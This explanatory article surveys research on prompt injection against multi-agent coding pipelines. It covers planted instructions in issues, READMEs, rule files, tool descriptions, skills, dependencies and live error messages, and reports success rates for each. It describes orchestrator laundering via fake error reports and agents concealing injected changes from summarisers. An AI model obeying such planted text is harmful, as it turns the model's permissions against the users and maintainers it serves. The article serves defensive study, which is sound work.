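# Prompt injection and task hijacking in multi-agent AI pipelines for software development

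## What are prompt injection and a multi-agent coding pipeline?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model should only process, such as a web page it has to summarise, and the model follows them. Simon Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, when the usual damage was a silly sentence from a chatbot. Language models now write, review and test software, often several of them together, with the permissions this work requires. An instruction planted in a bug report could therefore alter code that runs on the computers of people who never saw the report. Task hijacking occurs when an attack succeeds and one or more models pursue the attacker's goal instead of the user's or alongside it.

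### What an agent reads

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a file editor or a browser. The model writes out a step, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step based on that result. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes this as a cycle of thought, action and observation. The cycle lets a coding agent recover when a test fails, but it also means the agent keeps taking in text that nobody has checked.

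At each step, the model reads its context, one long text that the surrounding program assembles. For a coding agent, the context usually opens with system instructions from the company that makes the product. A project configuration file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads as standing instructions, may come next, followed by the user's request. The context then fills with fetched material, such as source files, documentation and discussion threads, and with runtime feedback, meaning the error messages, test results, logs and service responses that the agent receives while it runs software. If other agents are involved, their messages are also added to the context.

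People with very different rights over the project wrote these pieces. A maintainer wrote the configuration file, but anyone may have written the discussion thread. The model receives the pieces "glued together into a sequence of tokens" (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes.

Older software had a similar weakness. Careless programs built queries in SQL, the language for querying databases, by pasting in a visitor's input. A visitor who typed SQL instead of a name could then read or destroy the database. Engineers fixed this with the parameterised query, which sends the command and the input separately so that the database engine never treats the input as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, with one slot for instructions and others for data. By April 2023 he had concluded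 that current architectures made this extremely difficult, if not impossible.

David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A database has separate machinery for commands and stored values, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers can put markers around fetched text and train a model to favour its real instructions over anything in the data that looks like one. Both measures make the model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but neither rules it out the way a parameterised query rules out SQL injection. David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed. His argument is about existing models, not every possible design, but it doesn't depend on a model being weak or badly trained.

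### Who is attacking whom

Riley Goodside posted the examples that prompted Willison's article. He showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, would abandon a translation task and print a phrase of his choice when the sentence to be translated contained an instruction to do so. Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied such attacks systematically in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They built PromptInject, a tool for composing them, and found that simple handwritten inputs were enough to misdirect GPT-3. They classified the attacks by aim. In goal hijacking, as *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) summarises it, the attacker replaces the original task with printing a set phrase. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets the model to print part or all of its own instructions.

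These are cases of direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types input into the application to work against its developer's instructions. The harm is limited because the attacker mostly reaches his own session.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can inject prompts without typing them into the application. Applications had begun to fetch web pages, emails and documents for the model to read, so an outsider could plant instructions there and wait for somebody else's model to retrieve them. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chatbot, code-completion engines and test applications of their own. Their list of routes already included code that a developer imports from a public repository. They compared a model that processes untrusted text to a computer that executes untrusted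 code, a comparison that holds best where the model has tools. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs as usual and doesn't notice that one candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to approve him.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to talk the model out of its safety training so that it produces something its maker forbids. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. Willison complains that many developers confuse the two and conclude that injection is an embarrassment for the model company but not their concern. Greshake and colleagues added to the confusion by counting the bypassing of content restrictions as a form of prompt injection.

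Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but an injected request need not look harmful. Changing a build script or reading a settings file is ordinary work for a coding agent, and the legitimate case differs from the attack only in who asked for it. Triedman and colleagues, who study control-flow hijacking (an attack that changes which agent acts next and what task it receives), likewise deny that poor safety training in the individual agents is the root of the problem.

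### Borrowed authority

An older term from computer security, "confused deputy", describes a program in this position. The program has legitimate authority, and an outsider tricks it into using that authority on his behalf. Triedman and colleagues cite Hardy (1988) for the idea. The outsider gets the deputy to make a request it is authorized to make, so he doesn't have to break in or steal a password. David C recommends thinking of prompt injection this way, but adds that an engineer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". He concludes that designers should assume an attacker may come to use any tool the model can use.

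Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of three powers that makes it easy to steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An agent that lacks any one of them is much harder to use for theft. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software. The connector could let an agent read public bug reports (which anyone can file), read private repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes that others can see).

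The trifecta only covers leaks of secrets, but a coding agent can do damage without leaking any. An attacker who wants to put a flaw in the next release only needs the agent to read their text and be able to change the code.

### How several agents divide the work

A multi-agent pipeline is a set of agents with different roles that pass plans, code, reports and results to one another. One reason to divide the work is to keep test logs and command output from crowding the main conversation. According to OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation, a session flooded with them becomes less reliable, so it makes sense to give the work that produces them to a separate agent that returns a summary. Another reason is to improve the quality of the results. *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, from 83.5 to 87.2 per cent by placing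 it in a framework as a single agent, and to 89.0 per cent with a group. The gain was modest, and newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4.

The agents usually have the same roles as staff at a software firm. A planner turns a request into tasks, a coder writes the change, a reviewer reads it, a tester runs it, and a release agent merges and ships it. Systems connect these roles in different ways, and the connections determine which agents receive text from which others.

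In the simplest arrangement, agents work in a fixed order. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulated company that designs, codes and tests software in sequence. Two agents handle each subtask, one giving instructions and the other answering, until they agree on a solution. In the testing phase, a reviewer reads the code (static testing) and the system runs it (dynamic testing). *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists seven roles in ChatDev, from chief executive to tester. Some roles recur, and *Shadows in the Code* (2025) notes that the programmer works in both the coding and testing phases. Only the agreed solution passes to the next phase, without the conversation that produced it. Qian and colleagues chose this design to avoid overloading the agents with text. As a side effect, later agents see a result without its provenance, the record of where a piece of text came from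 and what influenced it.

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) also uses a fixed order, with five roles: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality-assurance engineer. Instead of chatting, the agents publish structured documents to a shared pool, and each agent picks out those that concern its role. The product manager can search the web, and the engineer can run code. Although these are separate agents, the engineer builds from the product manager's requirements document, so text written by strangers on the web could still influence the code that the engineer runs.

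In a second arrangement, an orchestrator, an agent or program that splits up the task, decides at each step which agent acts next. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three agents. A Commander takes the user's question and asks a Writer for code. It passes the code to a Safeguard to check that it is safe, and runs it only if the Safeguard clears it. If something fails, the Commander returns the problem to the Writer with debugging information. The orchestrator thus depends on two kinds of message, which Triedman and colleagues call data and metadata. Data is the content an agent produces, and metadata is the status reports, error messages and progress notes that steer the next step.

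Group discussion is looser still. In AutoGen's group-chat mode, a manager picks a speaker and broadcasts the reply to all the agents, so they share one context. In AgentVerse, a recruiter agent reads the goal and describes the experts it needs. The experts then either confer as equals or split into one solver and several reviewers. Chen and colleagues, who developed AgentVerse, prefer the second form for software. In their experiments, GPT-3.5 agents that began with the right answer sometimes gave it up after wrong feedback from another agent, even with no attacker involved. This caused about a tenth of the errors on one mathematics test. They did not see it with GPT-4.

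Commercial coding products have adopted these designs. By March 2026, according to Willison (2026), coding agents widely supported subagents, helpers to which a main agent hands part of its task. The setup guide in OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation for Codex, its coding agent, describes a pull-request review by three subagents: an explorer that maps the affected code, a reviewer that looks for bugs and security risks, and a researcher that checks the documentation of outside libraries. All three have read-only access in the example, but by default a subagent inherits the settings of the parent session's sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can touch. In the spring of 2026, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. By September, according to OpenAI, instructions in a project file could also trigger them.

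Anthropic's Claude Code also has subagents, as well as an experimental mode, off by default, for whole teams of agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead session that creates tasks on a shared list and teammates that claim those tasks and message one another through mailboxes. Each teammate has its own context and does not see the lead's conversation, but it loads the project's CLAUDE.md and nearly always starts with the lead's permission settings. If the lead runs with permission checks switched off, so does the whole team. Claude Code labels each message between agents as coming from another Claude session, not from the user, and a teammate cannot grant permission on the user's behalf.

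### A stranger's bug report

A small open-source library might have a public repository where anyone with an account can file a bug report, but only the maintainers can change the code. To save time, the maintainers have set up five agents that run in a fixed order to handle minor bugs. The first half of this pipeline is already common practice. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes using Claude Code or Codex to sort incoming pull requests on Osmani's own open-source projects. The last step, a release agent, is more ambitious, and neither ChatDev nor MetaGPT has one. Without a release agent, a person has to release a bad change before it reaches users.

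A stranger now files a bug report about a crash, with a log attached. The report also contains text addressed to any model that may read it.

| Agent | What it reads | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The bug report and its comments, the source code, the configuration file, web pages | Write a plan and assign tasks |
| Coder | The plan, source files, the configuration file, library documentation, error messages | Edit files on a separate copy of the code, run commands, install packages |
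| Reviewer | The proposed change, the plan, the coder's summary | Comment, approve, or send the change back |
| Tester | The change, the test files, test results and logs | Run the software and report pass or fail |
| Release agent | The review, the test report, the version history | Merge the change, start the build, publish the new version |

"The build" here means the project's CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery) system, which automatically tests, builds and releases the code when the repository changes. These systems hold their own credentials, and researchers have attacked agents inside real CI/CD systems.

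The maintainers have tried to follow the principle of least privilege, giving each agent only the access its role needs. The planner reads the stranger's bug report but cannot change the code, and the release agent can publish to every user of the library but never opens the report. Each agent's access looks sensible on its own, but together the agents connect a person who may only file reports to a credential that can publish software, through handovers the pipeline is designed to make. The release agent would be the confused deputy, publishing the stranger's change with the maintainers' authority because of an approval and a test report from agents it has good reason to rely on.

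The lethal trifecta can be spread across agents in the same way, so the pipeline can have all three elements even if no single agent does. The planner reads the untrusted content, the coder can reach the network when it installs packages, and the environment where the coder or the tester runs commands may contain private data.

### What counts as a success

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reached the attacker's defined goal. They use a rate because a model does not respond the same way every time. The result depends heavily on how the goal is defined. Perez and Ribeiro had one goal of making GPT-3 print a set phrase and another of making it disclose its prompt, and there is no reason to expect the same rate for both. Triedman and colleagues set a much stricter goal, which was to run the attacker's code on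 the user's machine or send out the user's data.

The definition of success matters even more in a pipeline, because an attack can succeed at early stages and fail at later ones. In an invented example, the stranger's text enters the five-agent pipeline in 100 trials. The planner copies the planted task into its plan in 60 of them. The coder writes the change in 30, the change gets past both the reviewer and the tester in 10, and the release agent publishes it in 5. A researcher who counts corrupted plans as successes would report a success rate of 60 per cent, while one who counts only published releases would report 5 per cent.

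A low success rate can still mean a high risk over repeated attempts. If the stranger can file twenty reports, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A real opponent would also make an adaptive attack, revising the text in response to the particular defence it faces. A rate measured with a fixed set of old attacks is poor evidence of how often an adaptive attack would succeed.

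## Where does an outsider's text enter the pipeline?

A stranger's bug report is the most obvious way for outside text to enter the pipeline, but the agents read other sources too. Different people can write to each source, and a model that ignores an instruction in one may obey the same instruction in another.

### Issues and pull requests

Work on a public project usually starts with an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or feature request, or with a pull request. Anyone with a GitHub account can open either, and the maintainers' own agents read it. According to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), these agents label new issues, review proposed changes, run inside the build system and write fixes, often with a token that lets them change the repository.

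An issue can contain hidden comments, which GitHub leaves off the page a maintainer sees but which an agent receives when it fetches the raw text. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for hidden text. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one for every 3.3 million items, and 39 of the attacks were in issues. The search could not catch attacks written in plain view, so the true number is probably higher. When they replayed the 43 attacks against five recent models, four never complied. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out eight of the attacks wholly or in part. Luna is small and fast, which makes it a natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue.

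Most of the hidden text addressed to AI was benign. Two thirds of it came from projects coordinating their own agents. For instance, one agent might leave a note claiming a task so that the others don't take it. Across ten projects, 47 of these notes recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment could post the same note, and it would work wherever the receiving software doesn't check who posted it. Nakibly and Babo did not test whether the software makes this check, and they saw no attack that copied a project's real notes.

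Careful maintainers limit how much authority an issue has over an agent. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) quotes a workflow in Microsoft's Azure project that instructs the agent to treat issue and comment text as untrusted and never to follow instructions in it. But an agent fixing a bug has to rely on the reporter's account of what is wrong and what should happen instead, so the report still influences what the agent does.

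A project could at least limit whose text can trigger an agent. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 1,033 add-ons from the AI-assisted category of GitHub's CI/CD service. Only 21 had an explicit setting for who may trigger them. With the others, a project has to remember to add its own check.

### Files and comments in the repository

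An outsider can't change the repository unless a maintainer merges the contribution. Once merged, the text stays in the repository, and every agent that later opens the file reads it.

How much an agent trusts such text depends on the file it appears in. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) measured this by placing the same injected words in different locations, one at a time. The study used seven harmful goals and ten long coding tasks, each built from two to five exercises in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work. Each trial planted the instruction for one goal, and scripts checked whether the agent had carried it out. The reported rates of harmful acts cover only trials in which the agent had read the instruction, so a low rate isn't due to the agent never opening the file.

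The table gives GPT-5.4's results, as percentages of trials, for the three goals where it was most vulnerable to text in files. A README introduces a project to newcomers, and a TODO file lists outstanding work.

| Where the instruction stood | List every project file for later collection | Write code open to SQL injection | Copy the system's account file |
|---|---|---|---|
| README | 86 | 79 | 17 |
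| TODO file | 61 | 59 | 0 |
| Code file | 19 | 11 | 2 |
| Data file | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Tool description | 100 | 97 | 100 |

For the other four goals, which included deleting the account file, the success rate was at most 10 per cent for every kind of file. Across all seven goals, GPT-5.4 followed the instruction 2.6 times as often when it appeared in a README or TODO file as when it appeared in a code or data file.

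Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect. The name describes behaviour, since they did not look inside the models for anything resembling trust. A plausible explanation is that a README, unlike a table of temperatures, normally contains instructions that a competent agent follows, such as how to install the software and run its tests.

Results varied even more between models. With the same fixed text in the coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the harmful goal in 67.0 per cent of trials, GPT-5-mini in 19.0, Grok 4.6 in 14.4, GPT-5.4 in 12.2 and GPT-5.6 in 0.6. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The low rates are real progress, but only against that one text. Guo and colleagues also trained a model against GPT-4o to write and place its own injections. In a separate set of office, travel and banking tasks, the trained model's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 in a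 third of 30 unseen cases. Three stock attack texts failed in all 30.

When injections failed in the same office, travel and banking tasks, GPT-5.4 silently ignored them in 66.8 per cent of cases and flagged or rejected them in the other 33.2 per cent. A maintainer whose agent resists an attack will therefore often not learn about the attempt.

### Configuration files

Agents load configuration files as instructions, so these files carry more authority than a README, and one altered file can reach a whole team of agents. Maintainers normally write these files, but many developers copy them from strangers. One public collection of rules for Cursor, an AI code editor, has more than 33,000 stars on GitHub. In some automated review systems, the file can come from the contributor whose change is under review.

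*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used that collection to test what a poisoned rule file can do. Its framework, AIShellJack, contains 314 attack payloads covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. Each payload is an instruction, written in ordinary technical language, to do something that requires a terminal command, such as reading stored passwords or creating a user account. The researchers put a payload into a rule file, opened a project in the editor and asked for routine code cleanup.

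When Cursor chose its own model, it ran commands matching the attacker's aim in 66.9 to 84.1 per cent of tests, depending on the project. GitHub Copilot, tested on one of the five projects, was more resistant. It ran such commands in 52.2 per cent of tests with Claude 4 Sonnet and 41.1 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the same project, Cursor ran them in 69.1 per cent of tests with Claude 4 Sonnet, so the program around the model also affected the result.

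The attack's success depended much more on the attacker's phrasing than on the user's. In a smaller test of 20 payloads, five versions of the user's request gave between 15 and 19 successes, while changes to the attacker's phrasing gave between 0 and 19. Removing the agent's access to the terminal would not have been enough to prevent the attack. In a variant where the payload asked for the command to go into the project's source code, the agent produced code with the malicious pattern in 277 of 314 tests, and that code would run the next time a developer started the program.

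These figures come from a May 2025 study, and later models have replaced the ones it tested. Liu, Zhao and colleagues ran each test once and turned off human approval of commands, which they say developers often do. They counted a partial match with the intended command as a success, but in a sample they checked by hand, 89.6 per cent of the successes had carried out the whole action. The 84 per cent therefore describes how an unsupervised editor behaved in 2025 and isn't an estimate for today's products. Guo and colleagues report low rates for GPT-5.6 and the newer Claude models, but those rates come from ordinary files and may not apply to files that the agent loads as instructions.

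### Tool descriptions and skills

Before an agent can use a tool, it reads the supplier's description of what the tool does and when to call it. With the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, the supplier may be another organisation running its own server.

With GPT-5.4, instructions in a tool description succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of trials for five of the seven goals (bottom row of the table above). They succeeded in 67 per cent for deleting the account file, which no text in a project file had achieved. The seventh goal, fetching a hostile web page and following its instructions, nearly always failed. Instructions at the end of the user's own prompt succeeded about as often as those in a tool description. Guo and colleagues included both places only for comparison and give figures for one model, but the gap between a tool description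 and a data file is too wide to be due to chance.

A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a particular kind of job. *PhantomSkill* (2026) explains that the agent usually sees only the name and description at first and reads the rest when it needs the skill. An attacker can therefore use the description to get the skill chosen, the instructions to redirect the agent, or the scripts to run code. *MalSkillBench* (2026) distinguishes these three places of attack. Yang et al. (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, note that developers design skills to alter an agent's internal state, its tool permissions and its understanding of the task.

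Publishing a skill takes little effort, and an installed skill typically runs with all the user's privileges. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two community registries that gather skills from public repositories without vetting them. The researchers scanned the 98,380 skills listed in January 2026 for suspicious patterns and flagged 4,287. They ran the flagged skills in sealed environments stocked with fake passwords and confirmed 157 as malicious, more than half of them published by a single actor. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

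That is fewer than two skills in a thousand, but it is a minimum because nobody ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. A month later, in the ClawHavoc campaign of February 2026, attackers targeted another registry, ClawHub, with fake productivity skills that stole passwords. According to *SkillGate* (2026), researchers counted 1,184 malicious packages, roughly a fifth of the skills there. An average over all registries would be a poor estimate of the risk of installing from any one of them.

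### Dependencies

Nearly every project relies on libraries that other people maintain, and the coder may install new ones while it works. A malicious library can do harm without prompt injection, because it runs as code on the machine that builds the project. With injection, the attacker can also direct the agent.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test attack on Codex through a software library. The company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, wrote a harmless-looking library and added it to a small program. A user then asked Codex to change the greeting that the program prints. During the build, the library detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote its own AGENTS.md. Codex treated the file as project configuration and inserted a five-minute delay into the program. Codex also added a code comment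 aimed at the model that summarises pull requests, and the summary left out the delay.

The red team reported this to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI replied in August that the attack did not add significantly to the risk of a compromised dependency, and that it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls that a fair assessment, since the attacker could already run code. A reviewer who read the changed code, and not just the summary, could also have seen the delay. But unlike a bad library alone, the attack put the delay in the project's own source code, as the work of the developer's agent, under a description that matched the user's request. The delay would therefore remain even if the team later removed the library.

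### Runtime feedback

After the coder writes a change, it runs the software and reads the output. Many people can influence that output, including the operator of a service the program calls, the maintainer of the test system, the author of a library that raises an error, and anyone whose input the program logs.

An outsider's text carries unusual weight when it appears in an error message during debugging, because the agent is looking for the reason its last action failed. Legitimate error messages often recommend an action, such as installing a missing package or correcting a setting, so a recommendation is no reason for suspicion. The program around the model can add to the effect. The framework in *CaveAgent* (2026) returns the output of each piece of code as a new user message, with a reminder to read any error carefully and fix the code. An outsider's text can therefore appear where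 the model normally receives its user's instructions.

An agent can't protect itself by ignoring the messages, because it would have no way to find out what went wrong. *ReLog* (2026) distinguishes debugging with access to the faulty code from debugging with only the logs and the calling code. An agent working with another team's service is often in the second situation. An orchestrator also depends on error reports when it uses them to choose the next step.

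*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), short for cross-boundary adversarial runtime injection, examines what happens when someone abuses this dependence. In its scenario, one developer runs a backend, the part of an application that stores data and answers requests, and another developer's agent has to repair a failing test against it. The backend's owner is entitled to report that a request failed, but he has no right to the other developer's passwords and files, and no access to them. If he is malicious, or if someone has taken over his service, the error response can include a request to read or change them. The agent is again a confused deputy, because it has the access that the backend's owner lacks.

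Fu and colleagues call this direct injection, because a live service delivers the text during the work and nobody has to plant it beforehand. It is still indirect prompt injection in the usual sense, since the user didn't type the text.

The experiment used the same small to-do-list application, built in Python, Go, Java and Rust, and ten malicious responses written with different goals. Some were meant to make the agent collect network details or send out a password, others to make it install an unwanted package, delete its history or add a login key for the attacker. All the secrets were fake. Five models worked on the repair in mini-swe-agent, a simple research program for running coding agents, with 15 trials of every combination. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the action.

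The attack succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials, or 94.8 per cent. The programming language made almost no difference. The attack succeeded least often against GPT-5.4-mini, at 86.3 per cent, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 99.0 per cent. Three of the ten attacks, including the unwanted package, never failed.

Attacks succeeded less often against commercial products. With the Python application and default settings, 61.3 per cent succeeded against Codex running GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7 per cent against Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 84.7 and 98.0 per cent for the same models in the research program. Both products blocked every attempt to loosen file permissions or add a login key, but this protection depended partly on wording. When Fu and colleagues rephrased these two attacks without changing their goals, between 33.3 and 46.7 per cent succeeded.

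### The same text in three places

To measure how much the channel itself mattered, Fu and colleagues took three of the goals and put the same text in a documentation file, in a log related to the failure, or in the service's response to the agent's own request. They directed the agent to the text each time, so the agent always read it. Each figure below comes from 45 trials.

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
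|---|---|---|
| Documentation file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Response to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

This need not conflict with the results of Guo and colleagues, who found documentation to be the most dangerous kind of file. They compared files only with one another and did not test live responses, so documentation can be the riskiest kind of file and still be much safer than an error message. The two studies also tested different attack goals. Fu and colleagues tested stealing a key, collecting account details and changing file permissions. The nearest equivalent in the study by Guo and colleagues, copying the account file, succeeded from a README in only 17 per cent of trials.

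The comparison may not isolate the effect of the channel. Fu and colleagues wrote their attacks to read like diagnostic messages. If they did so here too, the text would have suited a service response but looked out of place in documentation, and that difference would account for part of the gap. Text written for a README might narrow the gap. The increase from the log to the live response is harder to explain this way, since a diagnostic message belongs in both.

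Neither study shows how the newest models handle live feedback. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which almost never obeyed text in files, while the CARI experiments tested live feedback on older models. The CARI attacker must also already control a live component that the victim's agent has its own reason to call, which takes much more than a GitHub account. Fu and colleagues expect the attack to work beyond their to-do list experiment, but they do not claim that the same success rates would hold in production systems, where access controls and more complex code may hinder it.

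### What a live source can do

Unlike a file, which contains the same text each time an agent opens it, a service can respond repeatedly and adapt. One of the ten attacks used this to waste money. The service's response presented repeated failure as normal and included an instruction to keep trying, up to a set number of attempts. An ordinary repair used about 6,000 tokens on average. With the limit set at 100 attempts, successful attacks averaged 12 million tokens, about 2,000 times as many, and the worst case reached 45 million. The research program had no limit on the number of steps, and a cap would have cut the loop short.

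In another experiment, the service chose each response based on what the agent had already done, and led it from collecting network details to sending out a password. All three models tested completed the whole sequence in all 15 trials. Fu and colleagues also connected ten developers' agents to one compromised service, which had a different attack for each. When the agents ran GPT-5.4-mini, an average of 8.5 of the ten did what the attacker wanted. With the other two models, the average was at least 9.8.

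The attack could also spread to agents that had never contacted the compromised service. In this experiment, the first agent collected a network address, as the service's response instructed, and then created a new test file containing the same malicious instruction. A second agent with no memory of the first ran that file, did the same and created another. The chain continued through all five steps that the researchers had planned, with each of the three models. The experiment shows that such a chain is possible, but it does not estimate how far one would spread in a real project, where an agent may never run the new file or a reviewer may delete it.

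### Warnings and rules in the prompt

Fu and colleagues tried two defences that need only a change to the agent's system instructions. One was a general warning that test failures and tool output may contain unsafe instructions. The other was a list of forbidden actions, such as reading secrets, sending data out, changing permissions and deleting histories. They paired each attack with a similar legitimate request to see how much each defence interfered with ordinary work.

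| Defence and model | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| General warning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| General warning, GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| List of forbidden actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| List of forbidden actions, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The warning did little to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. The list stopped most attacks, but with it GPT-5.4-mini failed at four out of five legitimate requests. The list stopped attacks without blocking legitimate requests only in the case of the endless retries, which can be recognized by the number of repetitions. In that case, both models refused every attack and still rebuilt the cache once in response to a legitimate request.

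Most of the other pairs had no such sign. For example, an agent edits the same file in the same way whether it is adding a login key for the project's own deployment system or for an attacker. With the list of forbidden actions in place, both models refused to add the attacker's key every time, but they never added the legitimate one either. To tell the two apart, an agent would need to know who was asking and whether that person had any authority over the file. Fu and colleagues suggest that the surrounding system should track this and block actions that a message's source has no authority to request, but they did not build or test such a system.

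## How does one misled agent mislead the others?

In most of the CARI experiments, the agent that read the hostile text also acted on it. In a pipeline, one agent can read the text and another can act, and the one with the power to do damage may see only what the first reports. Triedman and colleagues showed how an attacker can exploit this separation, which the maintainers might hope would protect them.

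### How a report changes hands

An orchestrator receives data from its agents, along with metadata, such as errors and progress notes, that it uses to choose the next step. If a reading agent returns the text of a page, the orchestrator passes it to whichever agent needs it, but if the agent returns an error, the orchestrator looks for another way to do the task. Data and metadata both arrive as ordinary text, so an attacker who controls the content can make it look like a status report.

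Suppose the maintainers replace their fixed order with an orchestrator, and a stranger attaches a log to a bug report. The stranger has written the log to resemble an error that calls for further action. The orchestrator asks a reading agent for the log's contents, and the agent returns them exactly. The result looks like a failure reported by the orchestrator's own agent, so the orchestrator chooses a remedy and an agent that can carry it out, perhaps the coder with its shell. That agent receives an ordinary assignment from the orchestrator, with no mention of the stranger.

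The reading agent reported accurately and the others relied on their usual sources, so no agent in this chain lied or disobeyed. Triedman and colleagues describe this as laundering the attacker's request, which then looks like the output of a trusted agent. Signing the messages would not expose the problem, because the reading agent really did send the report.

Triedman and colleagues also define the attack formally. They treat the system as a directed graph, with agents as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A run is a chain of actions in which each output helps determine the next step. Control-flow hijacking leaves the chain unchanged until some agent A*ₖ* opens the hostile document *d′*, and then replaces the rest:

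A₁ → A₂ → … → A*ₖ*(*d′*) → steps chosen by the attacker

### Four models in three frameworks

Triedman and colleagues ran their experiments on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. With AutoGen, they tried three ways of choosing the next agent. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that keeps a written record of the task, Selector has an orchestrator without that record, and Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order. They used MetaGPT's component for analysing data by writing and running code, not its simulated software company with five roles. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all from 2024.

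In the main test, a user asked the system to look at a web page. The page led the system to download and run a file that would have given the attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers modified the agent that runs code so that it recorded a success instead of executing the attack. They ran each combination of three styles of false error and two wordings of the user's request ten times, so each model's figure in the table should represent 60 runs.

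| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mean of these results | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 67% | 58% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 70% | 64% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 77% | 58% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested | 53% | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 49% | 45% |

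The published averages range from 45 to 64 per cent, but the results for individual models give means of 49 to 77 per cent. For AutoGen, the averages for two tests were probably swapped. All three published averages for the web attack match the means for a separate test with local files, and the published averages for local files match the means for the web attack. A swap does not explain the small discrepancy for MetaGPT.

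With the corrected means, Round-Robin is the most vulnerable arrangement, although it has no orchestrator for an attacker to fool. An attacker can't change the order in which agents act, but each agent sees part of what the others did and can adopt the false remedy on its turn. So the maintainers' fixed order would not have protected them.

Success also depended on how the text reached the system. Attacks on MetaGPT through the local file succeeded only 2 per cent of the time on average. In AutoGen, the attack succeeded only about a fifth of the time when a single page contained both the false message and the program, and about a third of the time when the system saw the page as a screenshot. Stealing data from Crew AI took more steps than taking over the machine and usually succeeded less often. With GPT-4o in every role, data theft through the web worked in 27 per cent of runs, compared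 with 62 per cent for the takeover.

Triedman and colleagues compared their attacks with three older prompt-injection templates, which succeeded in at most 1 per cent of runs in every system where they tested them. They conclude that control-flow hijacking is a different kind of attack, one that targets the coordination between agents rather than one agent's reasoning. The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the new attacks also used more plausible text. Fu and colleagues later showed that a coding agent working alone will usually obey a convincing error message. A false error can therefore work without a pipeline, but a pipeline lets it reach agents that never open the hostile document.

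### When the members refuse

Triedman and colleagues also asked the systems directly to run plainly malicious code like the program in the web attack. GPT-4o refused in 72 per cent of those runs and never carried out the request in the rest, where it did things such as removing the malicious part or stopping with an error. Yet in the web attack, systems using GPT-4o ran the malicious code in 58 to 90 per cent of runs. GPT-4o-mini refused the direct request in 86 per cent of runs, but systems using it were hijacked in 43 to 100 per cent of runs in the web attack.

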